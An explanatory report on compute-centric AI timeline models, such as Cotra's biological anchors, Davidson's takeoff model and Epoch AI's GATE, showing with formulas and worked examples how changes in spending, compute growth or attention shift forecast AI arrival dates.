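# Simulating how a change in spending or attention moves AI arrival dates

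## The question and the parts of a compute-centric model

A compute-centric model uses the computing power that developers can put into training AI systems, and the efficiency of their algorithms, to forecast when an AI milestone will arrive. Forecasters built the first detailed models of this kind to estimate when very capable AI would arrive, but the same models can also estimate how far a particular event moves that date. For example, they can estimate how much earlier or later a milestone would arrive if OpenAI had never released its chatbot ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, or if investors had put 5% more money into AI in a single year.

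People ask how much spending or attention moves AI arrival dates in order to judge decisions. A laboratory that releases a popular product may draw money and rivals into the field, and a safety researcher whose method makes AI more useful may do the same without meaning to. How much that matters depends partly on whether AI comes a week sooner or a year sooner. People argued about this in early 2023 in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method behind ChatGPT. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that 2–5% more total investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across cognitive work) forward by one or two weeks, and that the same increase in one year only would bring it forward by less than a week. He said the answer depended on details such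 as how fast investment was growing anyway, how much of that growth had outside causes, and how quickly extra money meets diminishing returns. A simulation has to put a number on each of these, so critics can at least see which number they dispute.

### Effective compute

Training an AI system takes a very large number of arithmetic operations, which forecasters count in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications). The total for a training run is its training compute. It depends on how much the developer spends on the run and how many FLOP a dollar buys, a number that rises as chips improve.

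Algorithms matter too, because better ones reach the same ability with fewer operations. Software efficiency expresses this relative to a base year. If the algorithms of 2025 need a tenth of the FLOP that the algorithms of 2020 needed for the same result, software efficiency has risen tenfold. Tom Davidson's report on AI takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, multiplies the three factors together:

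**effective compute = spending on the training run × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency**

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends $100 million on a run in 2026, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, and software is ten times as efficient as in 2020. The run uses 10²⁶ FLOP, but its effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms, since a developer with 2020's algorithms would have needed ten times as many operations. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. If spending doubles every year while FLOP per dollar and software efficiency each double every two years, effective compute doubles twice a year, a fourfold increase.

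The formula makes the strong assumption that every improvement in algorithms simply reduces the compute needed, so that some amount of compute, perhaps an absurdly large amount, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. Someone who thinks AGI needs an idea that no amount of compute can replace will reject this assumption, or will put substantial probability on no amount being enough. Davidson's report also does not include data or training environments as inputs.

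The formula shows where extra money from a spending shock can enter the model. Money can immediately pay for a larger training run. It can also pay for researchers and experiment compute (the computing power used to try out ideas, rather than for the final run), which raise software efficiency some time later. Chip research raises FLOP per dollar, usually later still. Models differ a lot in which of these routes they include.

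### From a threshold to a date

To get an arrival date from a path of effective compute, the modeller needs a threshold, which is the amount of effective compute at which an AI system reaches the milestone. The arrival date is when the path first reaches that threshold. In the illustration above, suppose effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP at the start of 2026 and grows tenfold every two years, and the threshold is 10³¹ FLOP. Effective compute must grow 10,000-fold, which takes eight years, so the arrival date is the start of 2034.

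*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) draws the same crossing another way. The number of FLOP needed to train AGI falls each year as algorithms improve, the number used in the largest training run rises, and AGI becomes possible where the two lines meet. The date is the same whether software efficiency divides the requirement or multiplies the compute.

### The biological anchors report

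The simplest full example is the report that Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released in 2020 with the post *Draft report on AI timelines*. Her milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview published by Filan (2021), Cotra defined this as making the economy grow ten times faster, so that output doubles about every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her proxy for the arrival date was the date when some developer could afford the compute to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies of it were at work. She granted that this date could be too late, because a collection of specialised systems might transform the economy sooner, or too early, because a shortage of data or training environments might cause delays after the compute was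 affordable.

The hard part was the threshold. Cotra had no transformative model to measure, so she used the human brain as evidence that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence. Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need about ten times that. But how much computation "trained" the brain? One could count a single childhood or the whole of evolution. Cotra kept six answers, the biological anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report by a research group that studies trends in AI, gives these medians:

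| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 65% for all three neural network anchors |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, after 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | (as above) |
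| Neural network, long horizon | The same, after a million to a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | (as above) |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight covers the chance that every anchor is far too low. The "horizon" in the table is how long a learner must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost immediately, while a research project may take months to do so. Because each stretch of that length counts as one data point, training compute rises in proportion to the horizon. Cotra told Filan that her whole distribution for the compute requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

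The other half of the model, affordability, was much simpler. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this sum would then double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. FLOP per dollar would double about every two and a half years and software efficiency every two to three, each with its own ceiling. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by roughly 2.5 a year until one of them reaches its ceiling. All three depend only on the date, so AI's successes and failures along the way don't change spending in the model.

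For each year, the model gives the probability that the affordable compute exceeds the requirement. Epoch AI reports this probability as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) summarized the report's bottom line as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. When she released the report, she warned that its numbers were still in flux.

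Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) says Cotra's report was right about the importance of scale, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and the current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Higher growth rates probably explain much of the change. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa at METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, starts from compute that grows 2.6 times a year and software efficiency that grows fivefold. Combined, these give growth of 13 times a year, compared with Cotra's 2.5.

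### Two runs and the difference between them

To estimate the effect of an event, the modeller runs the model twice. In the baseline run, the inputs follow their actual or expected path. In the counterfactual run, one input is different and everything else stays the same. The date shift is the baseline arrival date minus the counterfactual one, so a positive shift means the change brought the milestone forward. In the illustration, the baseline run reaches 10³¹ FLOP at the start of 2034. If spending is twice as high in every year from 2026 on, the model reaches that level in the spring of 2033, a date shift of about seven months.

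A forecast of when AI will arrive and an estimate of how much something shifted that date inform different decisions. Cotra told Filan that her forecast was mainly useful for establishing whether transformative AI was plausible within 10 to 20 years. If so, a funder should work with today's machine learning researchers, and if not, slower and broader projects such as work with high school students would look better. Such a forecast estimates how long there is to prepare, but it doesn't measure how much any one product launch or funding round moved the date.

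An error in an input can also change the forecast arrival date without changing the shift. Suppose that the threshold in the illustration should have been 10³³ instead of 10³¹. The baseline and counterfactual forecasts are then both four years too early, but the shift between them is still seven months. This is encouraging because forecasters know less about the threshold than about any other input. The errors cancel exactly only while growth is steady. In a model like Cotra's, a higher threshold can delay the crossing until spending has hit its ceiling and growth is slower, and the same extra money then produces a larger shift.

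Errors in the growth rate do not cancel in this way. If effective compute grows tenfold every year instead of every two years, the baseline date moves earlier, to 2030, and the shift from doubled spending halves, to between three and four months. So the faster growth that made Cotra's median look late also affects any date shift computed from her numbers.

A model can forecast the arrival date correctly and still be wrong about how much a change in spending would move it. In Cotra's model, software efficiency improves over time regardless of spending, so doubling spending only buys a larger training run. In Davidson's framework, research spending drives progress in both software and hardware, so extra money that reaches research also produces better algorithms. Both models could be tuned to the same baseline path and arrival date and still disagree about what would happen if spending changed.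 A good fit to past trends is therefore weak evidence for choosing between them on this question, because we have observed only one history.

Most modellers also draw their uncertain parameters at random and repeat the simulation many times (a Monte Carlo analysis). To estimate a date shift, they should use each draw in both runs, with and without the change, and calculate the difference in arrival dates for that draw. If the two runs use separate draws, most of the difference within a pair comes from their different threshold values, which may move the date by decades, while the change being studied may move it by only weeks.

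### Later models and their milestones

Several later models keep the idea of effective compute but change other parts of the model. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, research spending and automation by AI speed up progress in software and hardware. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, also includes how the wider economy feeds back into AI development. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links the growth of compute to the length of task that AI can complete. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, follows the automation of coding and then of research judgement. METR's note simplifies that model from 33 parameters to eight.

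These models do not share a finishing line:

| Milestone | What counts as reaching it | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Economic growth becomes ten times faster | Cotra, in the interview with Filan |
| 20% automation | AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, by their economic value in 2020 | Open Philanthropy |
| AGI | AI can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional | Open Philanthropy |
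| 100% automation | The same, with enough computing power to run the copies that would replace everyone doing those tasks | Open Philanthropy |
| One-month time horizon | AI completes tasks that take a person a month, at a success rate of 50% or 80% | Whitfill and colleagues |
| 99% automation of AI R&D | AI can do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development | METR |
| Automated Coder | AI can replace a leading AI project's whole coding staff; the company would sooner lose its human programmers than the AI | *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* |
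| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can fully automate AI research, with judgement equal to the top human researcher's | *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* |
| TED-AI (top-human-expert-dominating AI) | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI leads the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* |

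In Davidson's definitions, AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. They need not have done so yet, so 20% automation can arrive before economic statistics show much effect. Cotra's milestone, in contrast, is an economic outcome.

A date shift always applies to one of these milestones, and the same change in inputs can move two of them by very different amounts. Whitfill and colleagues compared a continuation of past compute growth with a path on which OpenAI's compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays the one-month time horizon at 50% success by about four years, from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. AI reaches the 50% mark sooner, so more of the progress toward it happens during the years of fast growth, while most of the additional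 progress needed for the 80% mark happens after the slowdown begins.

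## How a change in compute becomes a change of date

In the simplest case, a lasting percentage rise in compute while everything else grows steadily, a short formula gives the date shift without a simulation. Larger models add delays, feedback and changing growth rates, but the formula is still a useful check on their results.

### The formula under steady growth

Suppose effective compute grows by the same factor every year. On a logarithmic scale, it follows a straight line whose slope is the growth rate G, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, for example, G = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Starting from E₀ today, effective compute reaches a threshold R after ln(R/E₀)/G years.

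Now apply a level shock that multiplies effective compute by 1 + x from today on (for a 5% increase, x = 0.05). The line keeps its slope but sits higher by ln(1 + x), so it reaches R after [ln(R/E₀) − ln(1 + x)]/G years. When we subtract this from the baseline wait, the threshold and the starting point both cancel:

**date shift = ln(1 + x) / G**

The shift is the time that effective compute would have taken to grow by that percentage anyway. In the earlier illustration, effective compute grew tenfold every two years, so G was 1.15. Doubling effective compute then moves the date by 0.69/1.15 = 0.6 years, the same seven months as before. Because the shift depends on the logarithm of the increase, a 100% rise moves the date only about 14 times as far as a 5% rise, even though it is 20 times as large.

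The way effective compute translates into abilities affects the arrival date, but it doesn't affect the shift either. Whitfill and colleagues start by letting time horizon be any smooth function of effective compute. If time horizon always increases with effective compute, each time horizon corresponds to one amount of effective compute, whatever the function's shape.

Researchers use this kind of conversion to express a one-off gain as time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, helped as much as multiplying training compute by 7.2 would have (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). The paper equates this with nearly two years of algorithmic progress. That figure is not a date shift, because it counts only the growth of software, about threefold a year. If compute was also growing fourfold a year, effective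 compute would have grown by a factor of 7.2 in under ten months.

### Whether software responds to compute

Investors and companies change compute, not effective compute, so to use the formula we need to know whether extra compute also improves software. Two extreme assumptions give a range for the answer.

For illustration, suppose compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. These round numbers are not far from published estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

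At one extreme, which we call the independent-software limit, software progress does not depend on compute, as in Cotra's model. A lasting 5% rise in compute then raises effective compute by only 5%. To find the shift in the arrival date, we divide ln 1.05 = 0.049 by the annual growth rate of effective compute, ln 12 = 2.48. The date moves 0.020 years earlier, or about 7 days. Doubling compute brings it forward by about 3.3 months.

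At the other extreme, all progress in software comes from compute. Call this the compute-driven limit. If compute grows fourfold a year, having 5% more of it at every date is exactly the same as having the baseline path 13 days early, because fourfold growth adds 5% in 13 days. Everything that depends only on compute then also happens 13 days early, including the experiments and the better algorithms that result from them. The whole path slides earlier by

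**date shift = ln(1 + x) / g**

where g is the growth rate of compute alone, here ln 4 = 1.39. A doubling is worth exactly six months. We don't need to know how much software improves per experiment, or even how fast it improves, as long as compute is the only cause.

The slide takes time because researchers ran their earlier experiments without the extra 5%. But while compute grows this fast, recent research makes up most of the total. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of the adjustment "on the order of months", so the delay matters little for a milestone several years away.

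For cases in between, let s be the percentage by which software efficiency eventually rises when compute rises by 1%. With g for the growth rate of compute and h for that of software,

**date shift = (1 + s) × ln(1 + x) / (g + h)**

Setting s to zero gives the independent-software limit, and setting it to h/g, about 0.79 in the illustration, gives the compute-driven one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the return to research on a path of steady growth as the same kind of ratio, software growth divided by the growth of research effort.

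In an appendix that models human researchers as also contributing to software, Whitfill and colleagues use figures that imply an s of about 0.3. With the illustrative growth rates, a lasting 5% change in compute then moves the arrival date by about nine days.

| Lasting change in compute | Compute growth per year | Independent software (3× a year) | Compute-driven software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4× | 7 days | 13 days |
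| 25% | 4× | 33 days | 59 days |
| 100% | 4× | 3.3 months | 6 months |
| 5% | 1.5× | 12 days | 44 days |

Christiano guesses that 2–5% more investment would shift the arrival date by one to two weeks. The first two growth rates in the illustration give a similar shift, between 3 and 13 days, if all the investment becomes compute.

The estimate of software growth only matters if software is at least partly independent of compute. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for training at small scale, to tenfold for all improvements together. If compute grows fourfold a year and software is fully independent of it, a lasting 5% change in compute moves the arrival date by about ten days under the lowest estimate and five under the highest. If software growth is driven entirely by compute, the same change moves the date by 13 days under any of the estimates.

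Some evidence suggests that a large part of measured software progress depends on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Software efficiency measured against the LSTM therefore rises as training runs grow, even if nobody invents anything. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they found that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data together made up 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

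The compute-driven formula is right for this part of software progress, and it applies without delay. Once developers have the transformer, the milestone needs some fixed number of FLOP, and the date depends on how quickly compute grows to that amount. But the extrapolation is long, since the largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters. The experiments also don't show whether more compute would have led someone to invent the transformer sooner. The results are therefore good evidence against software progress being fully independent of compute, but much weaker evidence that compute drives all of it.

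A shift of seven days is best read as an average, since developers release important new models months apart. Suppose they train one frontier model every six months. With 5% more compute, the same model will usually still be the first to cross the threshold, so the date doesn't change. But about one time in 25, the previous model was close enough that the extra 5% gets it across, and the milestone comes six months early. Averaged over all 25 cases, that is a shift of about seven days.

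### Temporary changes and changes in growth

The formula applies to level shocks. Other changes in compute leave a different gap between the two runs, and the shift in arrival date depends on the gap at the time of arrival. The table below gives compute in the counterfactual run relative to a baseline that grows fourfold a year.

| Change, starting today | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 4 years |
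|---|---|---|---|
| Level shock: 5% more from now on | +5% | +5% | +5% |
| Pulse: 5% more for one year | +5% | 0 | 0 |
| Growth shock: 5× a year instead of 4×, permanently | +12% | +40% | +144% |
| 5× a year instead of 4×, for one year only | +12% | +25% | +25% |
| Bringing-forward: 5% more this year, out of next year's budget | +5% | −2% | 0 |

After a pulse, meaning an increase that lasts only one year, compute returns to its old path. If software progress does not depend on compute, a milestone that arrives well after the pulse does not move. If software progress does depend on compute, the extra experiments produce better algorithms, but this lead fades as the baseline run catches up on the same research. A pulse should therefore move the date less than a lasting increase of the same size.

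A permanent growth shock, by contrast, moves more distant milestones more, because the gap keeps widening until the milestone arrives. The date shift is W × (1 − G/G′), where W is the baseline wait, G is the old growth rate of effective compute and G′ is the new one, so a milestone twice as far away moves twice as much. If the baseline arrival date is four years off and compute grows fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the shift is about four months when software progresses independently. In the compute-driven limit it is nearly seven months, ignoring the short time software needs to adjust.

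METR's paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), illustrates the difference between a change in level and a change in growth rate. It starts from OpenAI's o1, which has a time horizon of 39 minutes, and a trend in which the horizon doubles every 218 days. The horizon reaches one working month after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If the starting horizon is half as long as measured, reaching one month takes one more doubling, a delay of 0.6 years. If each doubling takes twice as long, the delay is 4.8 years.

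Economists make the same distinction for growth in general. In Jones (2021), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows. A one-off increase in research effort therefore moves the economy to a higher path without changing its long-run growth rate.

But a temporary change in growth becomes a level shock. Suppose compute grows fivefold instead of fourfold for one year and then returns to fourfold growth. At the end of that year, compute is 25% above the baseline run, and this lead lasts. It brings the milestone forward by about 33 days with independent software and 59 days with compute-driven software. The lead disappears only if growth later falls below fourfold for long enough for the baseline run to catch up. People who argue about a boom in AI investment should therefore say what growth they expect after it.

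That can happen when investors bring spending forward. Suppose they spend 5% more this year and take the money from next year's budget. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year, the same sum is 2% of next year's budget, so the later shortfall is proportionally smaller than the early gain. With independent software, a milestone this year would come seven days early, one next year would come three days late, and one after that would not move. If the investors would have spent the extra 5% from next year on anyway, there is no shortfall, and the runs differ only by a one-year pulse.

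The result differs if the event brings forward a rise in growth. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* distinguishes an "advancement", which moves the whole future path earlier by a fixed time, from a "speed-up", which compresses the path so that its lead over the original keeps growing. Ord is writing about all of human history, but the distinction fits compute well. In the compute-driven limit, a level shock is an advancement and a permanent growth shock is a speed-up.

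Ord also points out that if a speed-up is possible, it was probably going to happen at some point. Farming, for example, arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Whoever makes a speed-up happen now may therefore be responsible only for an advancement.

Suppose an event raises the growth of compute from fourfold to fivefold a year, and that without it something else would have done so a year later. The run with the event gets one extra year of faster growth, so its compute stays 25% higher than in the run without it. Both runs grow fivefold a year afterwards, so the event brings later milestones forward by about 30 days if software improves independently of compute, and 51 days if compute drives software progress. If nothing else would ever have raised growth, the same event would bring forward a milestone four years away by four to seven months. The estimate therefore depends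 mostly on what would have happened without the event, which is hard to observe.

### When growth slows before the milestone

All the shifts above are small because compute is growing so fast. At fourfold growth a year, the baseline run makes up a 5% gap in 13 days. If compute is growing only 1.5-fold a year near the milestone, closing the same gap takes ln(1.05)/ln(1.5) = 0.12 years, or about 44 days. This is the shift in the compute-driven limit, after software growth has slowed along with compute, from threefold to about 1.4-fold a year. If software progress is independent of compute, it continues at threefold a year, and the shift rises only from 7 to 12 days. Knowing whether software responds to compute therefore matters more when compute grows more slowly.

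When growth slows, the two paths on a logarithmic chart flatten. The vertical gap between them stays at 5%, but the horizontal gap widens. The threshold then matters again, because it determines where on the paths the milestone falls. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year until 2030 and 1.5-fold a year afterwards. In the compute-driven limit, a lasting 5% change in compute moves a milestone in 2029 by 13 days, and the shift approaches 44 days for a milestone well after 2030.

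Diminishing returns can delay a milestone until the slow period. In their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume that each doubling of compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. In a variant where the factor shrinks as compute grows, reaching a one-week time horizon takes more compute, and the slowdown delays it by seven years instead of two.

If we are unsure about growth near arrival, we should average the shifts rather than the growth rates. Suppose fourfold and 1.5-fold growth are equally likely. In the compute-driven limit, they give shifts of 13 and 44 days, which average 28 days. Averaging the growth rates before applying the formula gives only 20. A modest chance of slow growth can therefore contribute a large part of the expected shift.

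There are good reasons to expect growth in training compute to slow somewhat. Epoch AI finds that longer training runs have contributed about a third of this growth since 2018, and expects them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. The top laboratories have also expanded their compute faster than the world's total supply of AI compute has grown, which Epoch AI notes they can't do once they use most of that supply. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects the growth of global AI compute to fall from about 2.2-fold a year today to 1.25-fold by 2031. If the leading developers' training compute grew that slowly, a lasting 5% change in compute would move the arrival date by about 80 days in the compute-driven limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers exponential growth in the main inputs technically feasible until around 2030, and reports disagreement about what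 happens after that.

Effective compute could instead grow faster near arrival. In its time-horizon paper, METR expects substantial automation of AI research once AI can handle tasks that take people tens of hours. If effective compute were growing a hundredfold a year at that point, 5% more of it would bring arrival forward by only about four days.

The larger shifts under slow growth also assume that the extra 5% lasts through the slowdown. If growth slows because spending reaches a ceiling, such as Cotra's 1% of the largest country's GDP, extra investment gets spending to the ceiling sooner. Both runs then spend the same, and only the better software from the earlier years can still bring the milestone forward. If chip factories are the bottleneck, more money may just raise the price of chips. A method that gets 5% more useful computation out of every chip keeps its advantage even when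 spending or chip production stops growing.

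## How a shock to spending or attention becomes compute

The date shifts discussed so far all start from a given change in compute, but events rarely change compute directly. For example, a popular product leads investors to expect more from AI and offer developers more money, but developers can only use it to add compute once the chips have been made. Modellers represent investment by setting its path in advance, making it speed up when a trigger occurs, or letting simulated investors choose how much to spend.

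The simplest option is a typed-in path, where the user enters future spending or compute directly. Cotra's spending forecast and the slower path for OpenAI's compute that Whitfill and colleagues tested are both examples. When the user raises the path by 5%, nothing else in the model changes, so the extra money neither attracts nor deters other investors. The result is easy to interpret, but the user first has to estimate how much investment the event really added and for how long, which is the hardest part.

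### The wake-up in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses a trigger. The model is built on three production functions, formulas that calculate output from inputs, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each takes in capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity factor. All three are CES (constant elasticity of substitution) functions, a standard form in economics in which one input can partly replace another. Davidson sets them so that the tasks AI cannot yet do limit total output, however much AI does of the other tasks. In software research, compute for experiments takes the place of machines and equipment, so a shortage of it can also slow progress.

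The simulation moves forward in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and uses that to calculate the share of tasks AI can do. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, that share is 20% at 10³² FLOP in 2020 terms and 100% at 10³⁶. The AI then works alongside people in the three production functions, whose output determines the chips, algorithms and GDP of the next step. Spending on training also rises with GDP. If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster.

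In Davidson's model, governments and large companies "wake up" and invest much faster once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He expected this change because he thought AI systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, while investment in AI was then only in the tens of billions.

The wake-up raises the growth of inputs to hardware research from about 4% a year to 17%, and the growth of inputs to software research from about 20% to 25%. Davidson's figures imply that worldwide spending on chips then doubles about every three years, and that the share of the world's computing power used for the largest training run grows by a factor of two to three each year until it reaches a cap. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson bases the growth of chip spending on the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC, wartime munitions production and the time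 it takes to build a chip factory. He calls the investment numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

A user represents a shock to attention by moving the wake-up, for example by lowering the 6% threshold. Suppose the wake-up comes one year earlier than in the baseline run. Software research inputs then grow at 25% instead of 20% for one extra year, so they end up about 5% higher than in the baseline. Hardware research inputs end up about 14% higher. These are level shocks, because inputs in the baseline run grow just as fast once its wake-up comes a year later.

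The largest training run behaves differently. With Davidson's numbers, its effective compute grows about fivefold a year just after the wake-up. If it grew 2.5-fold a year before that, as in Cotra's forecast, the extra year of fast growth doubles it relative to the baseline. At fivefold growth a doubling takes five months, so a milestone in the middle of the scale-up comes about five months earlier. Once the training share has reached its cap in both scenarios, only the extra chips and research still help, so a later milestone moves less.

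Better chips arrive slowly in any case, because progress depends on cumulative hardware research, which includes decades of earlier work. Davidson estimates that each doubling of this total brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. But if annual spending growth suddenly rises from 5% to 17%, the total takes about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth. For a milestone a few years away, most of the effect therefore has to come from buying more chips.

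A trigger also changes the effect of a spending shock. A lasting 5% increase in training compute that begins before the wake-up, while effective compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, brings AI to the 6% threshold about 19 days sooner. Without a trigger, that lead would shrink to 11 days once growth sped up to fivefold a year. With the trigger, the fast growth also begins about 19 days sooner, so the lead stays at about 19 days.

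The real effect could be much larger if people respond to what they see before AI can automate 6% of tasks. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson warns that scaling up training runs might itself cause the wake-up and bring AI forward by many years. This is the main way one impressive product could matter more than the money it raises. The model can simulate the effects of an earlier wake-up, but the user has to decide whether the product caused one.

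AI companies' revenues or outside investors impressed by demonstrations could fund the increased spending, but Davidson models neither in detail and only estimates how fast total spending might grow. He considers the lack of profit incentives a significant weakness. AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to raise money for training runs much above, say, $5 billion, even after many people had woken up. He also worries that the wake-up only changes growth rates, with no one-off jump in spending. A user who thinks an event caused such a jump has to add it by hand.

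### Investors who optimise

Epoch AI's GATE model (*GATE*, 2025) replaces the trigger with a choice made by a social planner, a single imaginary decision-maker who runs the whole world economy. The planner tries to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over all future years, giving later consumption less weight than consumption today.

At every moment the planner divides the world's output between consumption and four kinds of investment: computing hardware, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner also divides compute between training AI and running it. More training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and more compute for running it supplies more "digital workers" to do them. This raises output, part of which the planner reinvests. The planner puts an extra dollar into chips if the consumption it makes possible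 later is worth more than any other use of the dollar. Because the expected gains from automation are so large, the planner invests heavily long before AI earns much money.

Several frictions slow this down. Computing hardware loses about 30% of its capacity a year to wear and obsolescence, so part of each year's investment only replaces what was there. Waste heat caps the world's usable compute at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, though that limit is very far off. The friction that matters most for a near-term shock is the adjustment cost, the extra expense of building up hardware in a hurry. In slightly rearranged form, the model's rule is

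**dollars paid per dollar's worth of new compute = [(1 + z)^χ − 1] / (χz)**

Here z is the new compute added per year as a fraction of the existing stock, multiplied by a parameter for how hard expansion is. The exponent χ determines how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI considers values above 2, because chip factories take a long time to build and depend on specialised equipment.

Suppose that χ = 3 and z = 1. The planner then pays an average of $2.33 for compute that would cost $1 without hurry, and the last unit costs $4. If spending on hardware rises by 5%, new compute rises by only 2.9%. The rest of the extra money covers higher costs.

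In such a model, an outside gift equal to 5% of the planner's compute budget adds almost no compute. The planner had already bought compute up to the point where more was not worth its cost, and the gift barely changes that point. The planner therefore cuts its own compute spending by nearly 5% and uses the money elsewhere, so the only lasting effect is that the world is slightly richer. If the user had typed in the spending path instead, the extra 5% would have stayed in compute to the end of the simulation.

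A loss is only a little harder to offset. If a fire destroyed 5% of the chips, the planner would build faster to replace them, and the adjustment costs would determine how long that took. The apparent level shock would become a temporary pulse. To shift the date for good, the user has to change something the planner cannot undo, such as a tax on hardware, a cap on training runs, the cost of fast expansion, or the planner's beliefs.

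A change in attention would most naturally enter GATE through the planner's beliefs, but in the basic version these can't change because the planner already knows exactly what AI will be able to do. An optional addition makes the planner unsure whether automation will continue to 100% of tasks or stop earlier. The planner learns the answer only when training runs grow past the point where progress might have stopped. Another addition, the "R&D wedge", makes the planner underrate the benefits of research, as a company would if its rivals could copy its discoveries.

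Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the wedge barely changes investment in 2025. When they also give the planner a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, instead of certainty of full automation, initial AI investment falls by more than a third, from 24% of world output to about 15%. This is the closest published result to a shock in attention, but the comparisons cover investment and economic growth, not arrival dates.

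Users can run such tests in GATE's online version, and the paper suggests taxes, subsidies and caps as experiments. But neither the paper's main text nor Potlogea and Ho's follow-up reports a run that changes spending and measures how much the date of full automation moves.

The baseline is a problem for any such run. By the default simulation, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, whereas the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centre project was to be spread over several years. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the gap may exist because companies capture only part of AI's benefits, because investors fear regulation or taxes, or because the model is wrong in ways investors can see, but they cannot say which explanation matters most. In *GATE* (2025), its summary of the model, Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions. The gap is a serious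 problem for estimating date shifts. If the planner already spends many times what real investors do, compute is far more plentiful than in reality and grows along a different path, so 5% more of it shifts arrival dates by a different amount.

### How much of the money is extra

The three kinds of model differ in their investment elasticity, the percentage change in AI investment when its driver, such as expected returns, changes by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% rise in expected returns raises investment by 5%. With a typed-in path, the elasticity is zero. In the Full Takeoff Model, human investment responds to returns only through the one large change at the wake-up. In GATE, the elasticity follows from the planner's preferences and costs.

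The adjustment costs partly determine how much new compute a rise in spending buys. The planner keeps buying until the last unit of compute costs as much as it is worth. In the illustration with χ = 3 and z = 1, if compute becomes worth 1% more, the planner buys 1% more new compute but spends 1.7% more, because every unit has become more expensive to add. If costs rise less steeply, with χ = 2, new compute rises by 2% and spending by 2.7%. An elasticity measured in dollars will therefore overstate the response in chips, and by a larger proportion when supply is tighter.

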